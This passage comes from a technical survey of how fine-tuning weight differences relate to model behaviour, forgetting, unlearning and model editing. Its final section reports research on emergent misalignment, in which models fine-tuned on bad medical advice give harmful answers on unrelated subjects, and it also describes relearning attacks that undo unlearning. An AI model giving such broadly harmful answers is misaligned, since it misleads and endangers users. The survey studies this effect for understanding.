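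Weighting by C also solves this problem. Making the scaling factor ten times as large makes the input coordinate ten times as large, which cancels the shrinking of the column, so tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) is the same for both pairs. Computing it requires running some text through the model, whereas computing the norms requires only the weights.

One reply is that fine-tuning from a shared base hardly moves along such symmetries. The loss doesn't change when a scaling factor g grows and the matching column w shrinks in proportion, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, g² − ‖w‖² stays constant. If g and ‖w‖ both start at 1, this difference is 0. Doubling g and halving w would raise it to 3.75, so such training can't make that change.

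The reply is weaker for practical training. Adam's steps don't follow the gradient exactly, so the quantity can drift. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, can also cause drift if developers apply it to matrices but not to scaling factors. The quantity can drift only a little in an instruction-tuned model whose total change is 5%, but much more in a specialist model whose weights have changed by 90%. The reply also fails if someone merges the scaling factors into the next matrix before releasing the model.

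### A small edit to one fact

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) changes a single fact in a language model by adding a rank-one matrix to one feed-forward down matrix. It can make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, for example. The weight difference has a stable rank of exactly 1, and it is small for the model as a whole because every other matrix stays the same.

Let k be the input that the matrix receives when the model reads the subject's name, and let δ be the change in output that would produce the new answer. The edit is

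ΔW = δ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this by k gives exactly δ. The factor C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller in directions where ordinary inputs are large, which limits its side effects.

A simpler edit, δkᵀ/(kᵀk), also changes the output for k by δ, and it has the smallest Frobenius norm of any edit that does. With C = diag(100, 1), k = (1, 1) and δ of length 1, the simpler edit has norm 0.71 and ROME's has norm 0.99. But the simpler edit's mean squared change on ordinary inputs is about 25 times as large, at 25.3 compared with 0.99.

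### A random change of the same size

Despite these examples, size may still be a good guide for the changes that real fine-tuning makes. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights changed by 12.7% in post-training, the stages of fine-tuning that turn a base model into a released assistant. For every attention and feed-forward matrix, Altaf drew a Gaussian matrix, scaled it to the Frobenius norm of the real difference, and added it to the base model. A second version kept the real singular values but replaced the singular vectors with random ones, which left every norm and rank measure unchanged. Altaf evaluated the models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

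| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base plus Gaussian change, first draw | 4.1% |
| Base plus Gaussian change, second draw | 4.8% |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model (base plus real change) | 64.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model plus Gaussian change | 11.9% |

Weight changes of the same size can therefore produce a working assistant or destroy the model's ability to do arithmetic. The version with the real singular values did about as badly as the Gaussian ones, so no formula based on singular values alone could distinguish the two outcomes.

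The comparison is complicated by a difference in prompts. Altaf gave the base models eight worked examples in plain text, but used the chat format for the instruction-tuned models. With the plain-text examples, the base model plus its real change scored only 19.9%. That version also kept the base model's embeddings, which post-training had altered. Much of the shortfall came from long, chat-style answers, 59% of which hit the 256-token limit. Of the answers that finished, 42% were correct, compared with 7% to 8% for the randomly changed models and 63% for the base. The real change therefore did much less harm than the random ones, even in this unfavourable test.

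The order reverses on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 18.1 for the base model, 33.1 after either kind of random change and 50.1 for the instruction-tuned model. Altaf's explanation is that an assistant no longer predicts plain web text well. How much behaviour changed therefore depends on which behaviour one measures. A random change of the same size is still a useful comparison, because it shows the effect of size alone on whichever test a researcher chooses.

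Altaf ran this test on one model and one task, and the change was large for an instruction-tuned model. A random change of 1% might do little damage.

### Some base models are more fragile than others

How much harm a change of a given size does also depends on how the base model was pretrained. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for the rise in the pretraining loss after a small change Δ to all the weights:

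rise in loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Here κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ, or how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move that way. The gradient term drops out because pretraining has already made the gradient small. The increase in loss grows with the square of the size of Δ, so doubling the size quadruples the increase. Keeping the size the same but moving in a direction with four times the curvature has the same effect.

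Pretraining can raise the curvature. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised the model's perplexity. The base models kept improving, so moderate extra pretraining still helped. Beyond some point, the growing sensitivity to noise outweighed that improvement, and more pretraining left the model worse after the noise was added. This point came earlier when the noise was larger.

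They explain the effect with a simplified network, the product of two d by d matrices, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if each weight then receives noise with variance γ², the noise does extra harm through the new feature, raising the loss by about 2dγ²σ. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss overall only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, learning any feature weaker than 0.2 makes the model worse once the noise is added.

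They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned released checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the developers of OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, so in larger models it may appear only after more pretraining, if at all.

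The number of tokens may not be the direct cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) added noise to pretraining checkpoints and measured sensitivity as the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. The developers of SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. In both models, sensitivity stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion call this evidence correlational.

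Watts and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied the final phase of training. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training led to less forgetting for a given amount of fine-tuning than lowering it over a longer period. Springer and colleagues always lowered the learning rate gradually to zero in their small models, so they can't separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of more steps at low rates.

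Developers can also reduce the fragility on purpose. Watts and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on a further 50 billion tokens with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low after a small harmful change. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, the model lost 40% less of its benchmark performance than one trained in the usual way.

Equal relative changes may therefore have different effects on different base models. A 5% change to one could do more harm than an 8% change to another.

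### Does an unchanged effective rank make post-training superficial?

*Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training changes little, based on the entropy effective rank of whole weight matrices (W rather than ΔW). In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, the effective rank was almost identical before and after post-training. For example, the key matrix in layer 4 of Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both models. On average, the effective rank was about 85% of the maximum.

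They conclude that post-training largely preserves the directions a matrix uses, and therefore the knowledge from pretraining. They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the hypothesis that alignment training mostly teaches style.

The effective rank depends only on the singular values, so the conclusion about directions doesn't follow. Randomly rotating every input direction of W would leave the effective rank unchanged but almost certainly ruin the model.

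Altaf reproduced the measurement for two of the pairs. Post-training changed the average effective rank of W by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. The Gaussian change that destroyed the model's arithmetic altered it by 0.50%. In all seven base and instruction-tuned pairs that Altaf measured, post-training and a random change of the same size each altered the effective rank by at most 0.5%. Any change of this size should leave the effective rank nearly constant, whether the change is superficial, deep or destructive.

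The real changes altered the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones did. Post-training therefore changes W in a more orderly way than noise does, but this is visible only by comparison with the random changes, and orderly changes can still matter a lot.

The hypothesis could still be true, because none of this shows that post-training is deep. Better evidence comes from what models write. Altaf cites Lin and colleagues, who found in 2024 that base and aligned models differ mainly on stylistic tokens. Raghavendra and colleagues found that reasoning keeps improving as post-training data grows, which counts against the hypothesis.

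### Timber and plain scaling

Wu and colleagues also built an editing method, Timber, on the effective rank. Instruction-tuned models tend to do better than their base models when they get one attempt at a problem, but worse when they get many attempts and need only one correct answer. Timber tries to restore some of the base model's variety without further training:

1. Decompose ΔW into its singular directions.
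2. Compute the entropy effective rank of ΔW and round it up to a whole number K.
3. Keep the K strongest directions and multiply the rest by a factor λ below 1.
4. Add the edited difference back to the base weights.

The seven models' average scores across five benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The largest gain reported for Qwen3-0.6B was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.74% to 28.79%.

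Timber's edit is very small. In Qwen3-0.6B, the K strongest directions make up 83% of all directions and hold 98.9% of the energy, so Timber changes only the remaining 1.1%. The gain on GPQA-Diamond came with λ = 0.8, which removes a fifth of this remainder. That is about 2% of the norm of ΔW and 0.27% of the norm of W, not much more than the error from storing the weights in bf16. Removing the remainder completely left accuracy at 23.40%. If the weakest directions were lowering accuracy, removing them should have raised it at least a little.

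With four answer options, guessing would score 25%, so the unedited model did no better than chance. A five-point gain is ten more correct answers. The choice of λ may also have inflated the results. Wu and colleagues say they chose λ for each model from three values, based on scores on a separate set of competition problems. Yet for all seven models, the chosen value also gave the best or joint-best average on the five reported benchmarks.

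Altaf compared Timber on Qwen3-0.6B with a cruder edit that multiplies the whole of ΔW by one factor per matrix:

| Edit | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, eight attempts | GPQA-Diamond, one attempt | GPQA-Diamond, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 46.6% |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% | 26.9% | 46.0% |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 63.1% | 85.9% | 26.4% | 47.5% |
| Whole difference scaled down | 65.8% | 87.8% | 22.9% | 54.0% |

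Timber had no measurable effect on either benchmark. On GSM8K, plain scaling by an average factor of 0.75 raised accuracy by 3.4 points with one attempt and 2.7 with eight, and both gains were larger than chance would easily explain. On GPQA-Diamond, Altaf matched the scaling to a stronger edit, with a factor of about 0.66, so the last row describes a different model on each benchmark.

The GPQA-Diamond results for plain scaling probably mean little. The drop with one attempt is within the margin of error, and the rise with four attempts could come from more varied guessing. Guessing at random gets 68% of the questions right at least once in four attempts, while always choosing the same option gets only a quarter right.

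Altaf's results rule out a five-point gain from Timber under these settings, but not a gain of one to three points. Altaf used a different prompt from the original experiments and a shorter limit on answers, and did not test the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering. Wu and colleagues report that Timber's advantage in that mode grows with the number of attempts.

Plain scaling isn't reliably better either. When Wu and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, a factor of 0.95 helped slightly and lower factors quickly made the model worse. *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, by Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues, studies the same kind of scaling as a way to recover abilities that instruction tuning has weakened. The best factor seems to depend on the model and the task. Still, in Altaf's comparison on GSM8K, the effective rank didn't help in choosing what to shrink.

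### Do a few directions suffice?

The second inference is that if the stable rank is low, a few directions are enough. *LoRE-Merging* (2025), a method for combining fine-tuned models, uses similar reasoning to argue that because weight differences often have a limited number of dominant singular values, low-rank estimates of them should interfere less with one another.

A low stable rank doesn't guarantee that the dominant directions hold most of the energy, as the earlier worked matrix showed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average stable rank of ΔW is 12% of the maximum. When Altaf used each matrix's stable rank as the number of top directions to count, those directions held only 41% of the energy.

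Keeping only those directions, about an eighth of the total, lowered accuracy on the first 300 GSM8K problems from 63.4% to 59.3%, and the share of answers that reached a final result from 96.5% to 90.6%. It is hard to tell how much of post-training's effect survived, because Altaf did not test the base model in the same chat format. Deleting only the weakest 17% of directions, which hold 1.1% of the energy, made no measurable difference. This fits the earlier finding by Borodin and colleagues that larger models can lose half or more of the directions in ΔW without measurable harm. However, you can't work out from the stable rank how many weak directions a model can lose.

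Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tested the strong and weak directions separately. They used DPO to train LoRA differences with a rank of 64, and split each into a head of the 16 strongest directions and a tail of the other 48. One run trained mostly on tasks with short, direct solutions, and the other had more tasks that need several steps. They then added the head, the tail or both to the same base model. The table averages their results over two wordings of each task:

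| Model | Tasks like those in training | Unfamiliar tasks | Tasks designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.5% | 6.2% | 29.2% |
| Direct run, full difference | 22.8% | 5.3% | 50.0% |
| Direct run, head only | 0.9% | 2.7% | 13.2% |
| Direct run, tail only | 14.5% | 6.2% | 28.9% |
| Multi-step run, full difference | 23.0% | 2.1% | 49.9% |
| Multi-step run, head only | 4.3% | 16.0% | 45.0% |
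| Multi-step run, tail only | 14.5% | 6.2% | 28.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head, the 16 strongest directions of the weight difference, has the main effect on behaviour, because the tail alone barely changes the model's behaviour. But in the direct run, the head-only model did worse than the base model on all three kinds of task. Averaged over the six scores behind the table, the head-only model is also further from the fully trained model than the base model is. It differs from the trained model by 20.5 points in the direct run and 12.5 in the multi-step run, compared with 10.2 and 11.1 for the base model.

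The effects of the two parts are therefore not additive. If they were, removing a tail that changes nothing by itself would also leave the full difference's effect unchanged. The tail seems to correct or complete what the head does. A tail from the other run doesn't have the same effect. Combining the multi-step run's head with the direct run's tail gave a model that still differed from the full multi-step model by 10.8 points.

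A change in output format may explain part of the collapse. The scoring counted only text after a fixed marker, so a model that stopped writing the marker would score close to zero even if it could solve the tasks.

They also tested whether a model can learn with the head alone, by cutting the difference back to its 16 strongest directions after every training step. The multi-step run then reached 19.8% on tasks like those in training, compared with 32.5% for normal training and 13.9% for the base model in that experiment. This doesn't show that 16 directions are too few. Once 16 directions are in place, a new one survives the cut only if a single step makes it stronger than one of them, so directions that would grow slowly are removed before they can build up. Ordinary LoRA with a rank of 16 doesn't have this problem. The results also come only from LoRA, and full fine-tuning could behave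 differently.

The directions that suffice need not be the strongest. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports that the part of a reinforcement-learning weight difference that improves reasoning lies largely in the space spanned by the base model's singular directions. If so, choosing directions by their relation to W may work better than ranking them by their singular values in ΔW.

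### What compression shows

Two 2024 methods for compressing weight differences suggest that keeping many directions roughly works better than keeping a few precisely. One of them, Delta-CoMe, stores the strongest singular vectors with more bits and weaker ones with fewer. According to Altaf's summary, its developers found that simply cutting the difference to a low rank hurt the model.

BitDelta stores only the sign of each entry of ΔW, plus one scale for the whole matrix. It doesn't use singular directions, yet it loses little performance. If the entries of ΔW follow a Gaussian distribution, the best such approximation misses 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the energy. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the signs take up as much space as 128 singular directions (3% of the total) stored at 16 bits.

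BitDelta's success also shows that energy is an unreliable measure of how much behaviour is preserved. BitDelta can preserve a model's behaviour while getting a third of the energy wrong, whereas keeping only the 16 strongest directions in Zhang and colleagues' direct run left the model worse than before training. An auditor who keeps only the top direction of ΔW may still recognise what a model was trained to do, but anyone who wants the trained model's full behaviour has to test the compressed difference on the tasks themselves.

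## Whether the size of the change predicts forgetting and other side effects

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. They measure it as a drop in the average score on unrelated benchmarks or a rise in the loss on pretraining text. If the size of ΔW predicted forgetting, a developer could compare fine-tuned models without running these tests. In the most direct comparison so far, measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while a measure of how far the model's outputs had moved explained 96%. Size is more informative when the models being compared are alike in almost every other way.

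### A comparison of predictors in a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. That required hundreds of complete training runs, too many to do with a language model, so they built a small test called ParityMNIST. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a label from 0 to 9. The label counts as correct if it and the digit are both even or both odd. Many output distributions are therefore equally accurate, just as many answers can solve the same maths problem.

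The network has three layers and about 536,000 weights. It was pretrained on 500 digit images and 500 pictures of clothing from a dataset called FashionMNIST, then fine-tuned on digits alone. Forgetting is the accuracy it lost on clothing. There were five kinds of fine-tuning:

- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5
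- SFT with labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to the base model
- reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct parity
- the same reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues ran each kind with 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two passes through the data. Including checkpoints saved during training, this gave about 500 networks per kind. They then fitted a quadratic curve for each measure and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

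| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | 0.58 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |
| L2 distance between hidden activations | 0.55 |
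| L1 distance between hidden activations | 0.52 |

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Rank and sparsity have no score because every weight difference had full rank and none was sparse in float32, so neither property could distinguish one run from another. The table also omits stable rank, which might have varied between runs, and the plain Frobenius norm, whose score can't be worked out from the other scores.

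The norm is a useful predictor of forgetting, with an R² of 0.58, but some networks moved a long way without forgetting and others forgot after moving only a little. This may be partly because the norm depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, as described earlier.

### KL divergence to the base model

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outputs:

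KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Forward KL uses the base model as p and the fine-tuned model as q, and reverse KL swaps them. Both are averages over inputs from the new task.

Suppose that for an input of 6, the base model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20%. SFT on the label 0 might change this to 96% for 0 and 1% for each of the other four. The network is still always right about parity, but the forward KL is 2.08 and the reverse KL is 1.39. If the other four fall to 0.1% each, the forward KL rises to 3.92 and the reverse KL only to 1.58. Forward KL is especially large when fine-tuning makes outputs that were common under the base model very unlikely. A network that kept the original 20% for each even label would be just as accurate, with a KL of zero.

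Removing the wrong labels from the base model's probabilities and rescaling the rest to add up to one gives the distribution of correct labels closest to the base model. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting. The output distribution a network learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

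Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base model because it trains on answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions. Reinforcement learning still forgot less than SFT when it learned only from correct answers. An offline method that learned from both correct and wrong answers, all taken from other models, forgot roughly as much as SFT.

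They also offer a theorem that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully accurate model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. This doesn't quite match the experiment, because the best predictor in the table is forward KL, but the two directions of KL are almost equal for small changes.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared weight measures only in the small network. In their language-model runs, on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They give no such figures for norms, so it is unknown how much better KL would predict forgetting in those runs. KL has a built-in advantage because it measures behaviour directly.

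### Fisher weighting

Fisher weighting tries to make a distance between weights act like a KL divergence, by counting changes to sensitive weights more heavily. For each weight θᵢ, one takes the derivative of the log probability of an output, squares it, and averages over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Fisher-weighted distance = √(F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + …)

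Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y for input x, and Δᵢ is the change in weight i. A weight that hardly affects the output has an Fᵢ near zero, so even a large change to it adds little to the distance.

The justification is that, for small changes, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher matrix and the Fᵢ are its diagonal entries. For the ParityMNIST network, the full matrix would have almost 290 billion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have Fᵢ = 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 gives ΔᵀFΔ = 0.038. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.002, because the effects nearly cancel. The diagonal alone gives 0.02 in both cases.

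Shenfeld and colleagues found that a Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm, and much worse than a KL divergence that used no old-task data. They had computed the Fisher weights on inputs from the old task, which should have helped. If they kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, the missing interactions between parameters may be part of the reason. The Fisher approximation also fails when changes are large, and many of their runs used high learning rates.

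### Replications and challenges

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzle, it was 42.0%. Most of the advantage remained without the explicit KL penalty, so the penalty was not its main source.

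Their evidence for KL as a predictor is weaker. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). This is partly because the calculation pools tasks on which KL has very different scales. KL ranged from about 800 to 1,250 for SFT on Countdown and from 25 to 61 for SFT on instruction following. Calculated separately for each task from their figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both Countdown and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

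Even these higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which has low KL and little forgetting, and SFT, which has more of both. Chen and colleagues also compared SFT on a larger model's answers with SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. The run with the higher KL led to more forgetting in only two of six such comparisons. They estimated each KL from 100 examples, so noise may have reversed some of these results. Still, their data give little support for using KL to predict which of two SFT runs will cause more forgetting.

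There is also a theoretical objection to measuring KL on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on KL over inputs from the old task. The simplest version of such a limit concerns a single answer. If scores run from 0 to 1, then

loss in average score ≤ √(KL / 2)

An old-task KL of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to at most 10 percentage points. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee, because a model can change its answers to old inputs without changing its answers to new ones. The paper concludes that staying close to the old model on current data prevents forgetting only if those data are similar enough to the old data. The new-task measure is attractive because developers rarely have all the old data.

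*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the output distribution has an old and a new component. It proves that the best solution under reverse KL keeps the right share of probability on the old component. Training can still shift the old component, but only slightly when the two components hardly overlap. In this model the components have separate parameters, whereas old and new tasks in a real network share most of their weights.

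Some researchers already assume that the size of the change predicts forgetting, although how generally this holds is not settled. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on training a model with its own outputs as the teacher, derives predictions about forgetting from this assumption.

### Intruder dimensions

A single norm may also predict forgetting poorly because it ignores where the change lies. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that the base matrix did not have, and called them intruder dimensions. Their procedure for one matrix is as follows:

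1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W and W + ΔW.
2. Take the k strongest output singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, for example the top ten.
3. Compute the cosine of each with every output singular vector of the base matrix. Ignore the sign, which is arbitrary.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if its largest cosine is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

A vector can have a small cosine with every base vector even though together they span the whole space. For example, an equal mix of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

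The threshold can also produce false positives. If fine-tuning blends five base directions equally, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.447 with each of them and counts as an intruder, even though it is only a combination of existing directions. This happens most easily where singular values are close together, because even a small ΔW can then mix their directions.

LoRA produced intruders in the top ten at ranks up to at least 256 in LLaMA-2-7B, and consistently at ranks up to 16 in the smaller RoBERTa-base. Full fine-tuning produced almost none. This is partly because a LoRA change is more concentrated. Suppose W has singular values of 50, 20, 10 and less, and ΔW has a Frobenius norm of 12. If the whole change lies in one direction unlike those of W, that direction becomes about the third strongest in the fine-tuned matrix. If the change is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each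 has a strength of only 0.38 and can do little more than tilt W's strongest directions.

LoRA's first training step already has this concentrated form. With G as the gradient for the whole matrix and η as the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent gives

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² GAᵀA

The factor AᵀA projects the change onto at most r input directions. Multiplying two trained matrices then widens the gap between strong and weak directions, as the earlier experiment with a frozen A showed. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders in the RoBERTa experiments, where full fine-tuning used 10⁻⁵ and LoRA with r = 8 used 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from their usual learning rates.

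Forgetting tended to increase with the number of intruder dimensions. The rank correlation was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and training lengths, and 0.59 in LLaMA-2-7B. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and accuracy on the new task. However, higher learning rates and longer training also make ΔW larger, so these correlations can't separate the effect of intruder dimensions from the effect of ΔW's size.

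To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ, where 1 leaves it alone and 0 removes it. The table gives percentage changes in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused and in accuracy on the new task:

| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Forgetting | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | −25.2% | +1.8% |
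| LLaMA-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.5 | −8.3% | −3.3% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −13.3% | −18.7% |

Mild shrinking often reduced forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task, but strong shrinking could hurt that performance substantially, especially at low ranks, where one direction holds more of what the model learned.

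As a control, they shrank a neighbouring direction from the base matrix, and forgetting rose. But this moves the weights further from the base model, while shrinking an intruder moves them back towards it. A fairer control would scale down all of ΔW, changing the weights by the same norm as shrinking the intruder does. Without that control, the experiment shows that undoing part of a LoRA change reduces forgetting, but it doesn't show that intruders are the best part to undo.

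Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning on one task usually caused more forgetting than LoRA despite adding almost no intruders. But when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, each task added new intruders to the LoRA models, and they forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. The lowest-rank LoRA models forgot the most.

### Smooth and uneven changes

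*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) connects forgetting to how much the change varies between neighbouring singular directions of the base matrix. The researchers compared LoRA and other methods that train few weights, and measured both the new skill and performance on three benchmarks of general ability. For each singular direction, they calculated how much fine-tuning altered its strength and how much energy ΔW has along its input vector. They call a change regular if neighbouring directions have similar values, and spiky if the values differ sharply.

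The method with the best balance was orthogonal fine-tuning, which multiplies W by a rotation instead of adding a low-rank matrix. A rotation leaves all the singular values of W unchanged, however large ΔW becomes. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, in percentage points:

| Method | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, SFT | +15.3 | −12.7 |
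| LoRA with r = 8, SFT | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning, SFT | +11.6 | −2.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | +12.3 | +1.7 |
| LoRA with r = 8, reinforcement learning | +10.8 | +1.3 |

Huang and colleagues report smooth changes for orthogonal fine-tuning and spiky ones for LoRA under SFT, and suggest that spiky changes interfere more with what the model knew. This fits the intruder results, since a few strong new directions would also make the values uneven. But they describe the patterns as tendencies and give no correlation between spikiness and forgetting. Their results are also inconsistent with this explanation in one comparison, since LoRA's changes looked less regular than those of full fine-tuning, yet LoRA lost less general ability at every rank they tried on this task.

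They also tested the effect of size directly by scaling the change in fine-tuned models back towards the base model. In the orthogonal model, reducing the strength of the rotation to 0.4 raised the gain in mathematics from 11.6 to 12.8 points and turned a 2.6-point loss in general ability into a 0.6-point gain. Models trained with many of the other methods kept most of their new skill at 0.2 to 0.3 of the full change, while their general ability recovered considerably.

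The approximation from the previous section helps explain this. If the harm grows with the square of the size, scaling a change to 0.4 of its original size leaves 16% of the harm. Size predicts harm well here because the direction stays the same. The changes made by LoRA and full fine-tuning also differ in direction, which the norm alone can't account for.

### Weight distance and relearning

In one case from unlearning research, the distance between weights is informative even though its direction varies. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples, the forget set, without retraining the whole model. The removal often doesn't last. In language models, later fine-tuning on a few examples, even seemingly unrelated ones, can bring the removed knowledge back.

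Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied the problem in small image classifiers, where they could train a reference model that had never seen the forget set. In one experiment, they tried to make a network forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several unlearning methods cut accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, matching the reference model. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks only on the remaining training data. Accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly 100%, but stayed at 50% for the reference model.

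Two properties of the weights predicted how well a network resisted this recovery. The first was L2 distance from the original network, which is the Frobenius norm of the change over all the weights. Networks farther from the original resisted better. The second was whether performance stays good along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed unlearning methods that push the weights away from the original, and these were much more resistant than methods that act only on outputs or internal representations. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that distance matters, though such methods may also change other things.

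The networks being compared have the same architecture, starting weights and forget set, and they all face the same kind of relearning attack. Many also have similar accuracy on the forget set just after unlearning, so their outputs on that set do little to predict which will recover. Distance can therefore add information that a behavioural test misses.

The distance may partly measure how much training an attack needs. Most of the attacks lasted ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, or about 3,900 steps. If they used Adam, as pretraining did, they could move a typical weight by at most about 0.04. A longer attack might move the weights further. Rescaling the weights can also make distance misleading, as it can in language models, because these classifiers normalise the output of each convolution. The results also come from image classifiers with a well-defined forget set,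 and it is much harder to specify such a set for knowledge in a language model.

### The norm of narrow and broad solutions

Researchers have also used the norm to compare different solutions to the same training task. Models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, sometimes give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only about medicine. They could train a model that did, but only by adding a KL penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When they scaled this narrow solution and the broadly misaligned one to the same norm, the broad one fitted the training data better.

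A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every question has a value of 1 on a general feature, and medical questions also have 0.5 on a medical feature. Training has to find two weights that produce a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions, whose features are (1, 0.5). The solution with the smallest norm is (0.8, 0.4), with norm 0.89, and it gives other questions, whose features are (1, 0), a harmfulness of 0.8. A narrow solution must give those other questions a harmfulness of zero, so it can't put any weight on the general feature. Its weights have to be (0, 2), which have a norm of 2.

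The norms of the two solutions can be compared because both solutions start from the same model, fit the same harmful data and use the same kind of trainable weights. Under these conditions, the norm measures how far the weights must move for each solution to reach a given training loss. Gradient-based training from a shared start often reaches solutions that need less movement, which could explain why it produces the broad solution by default.

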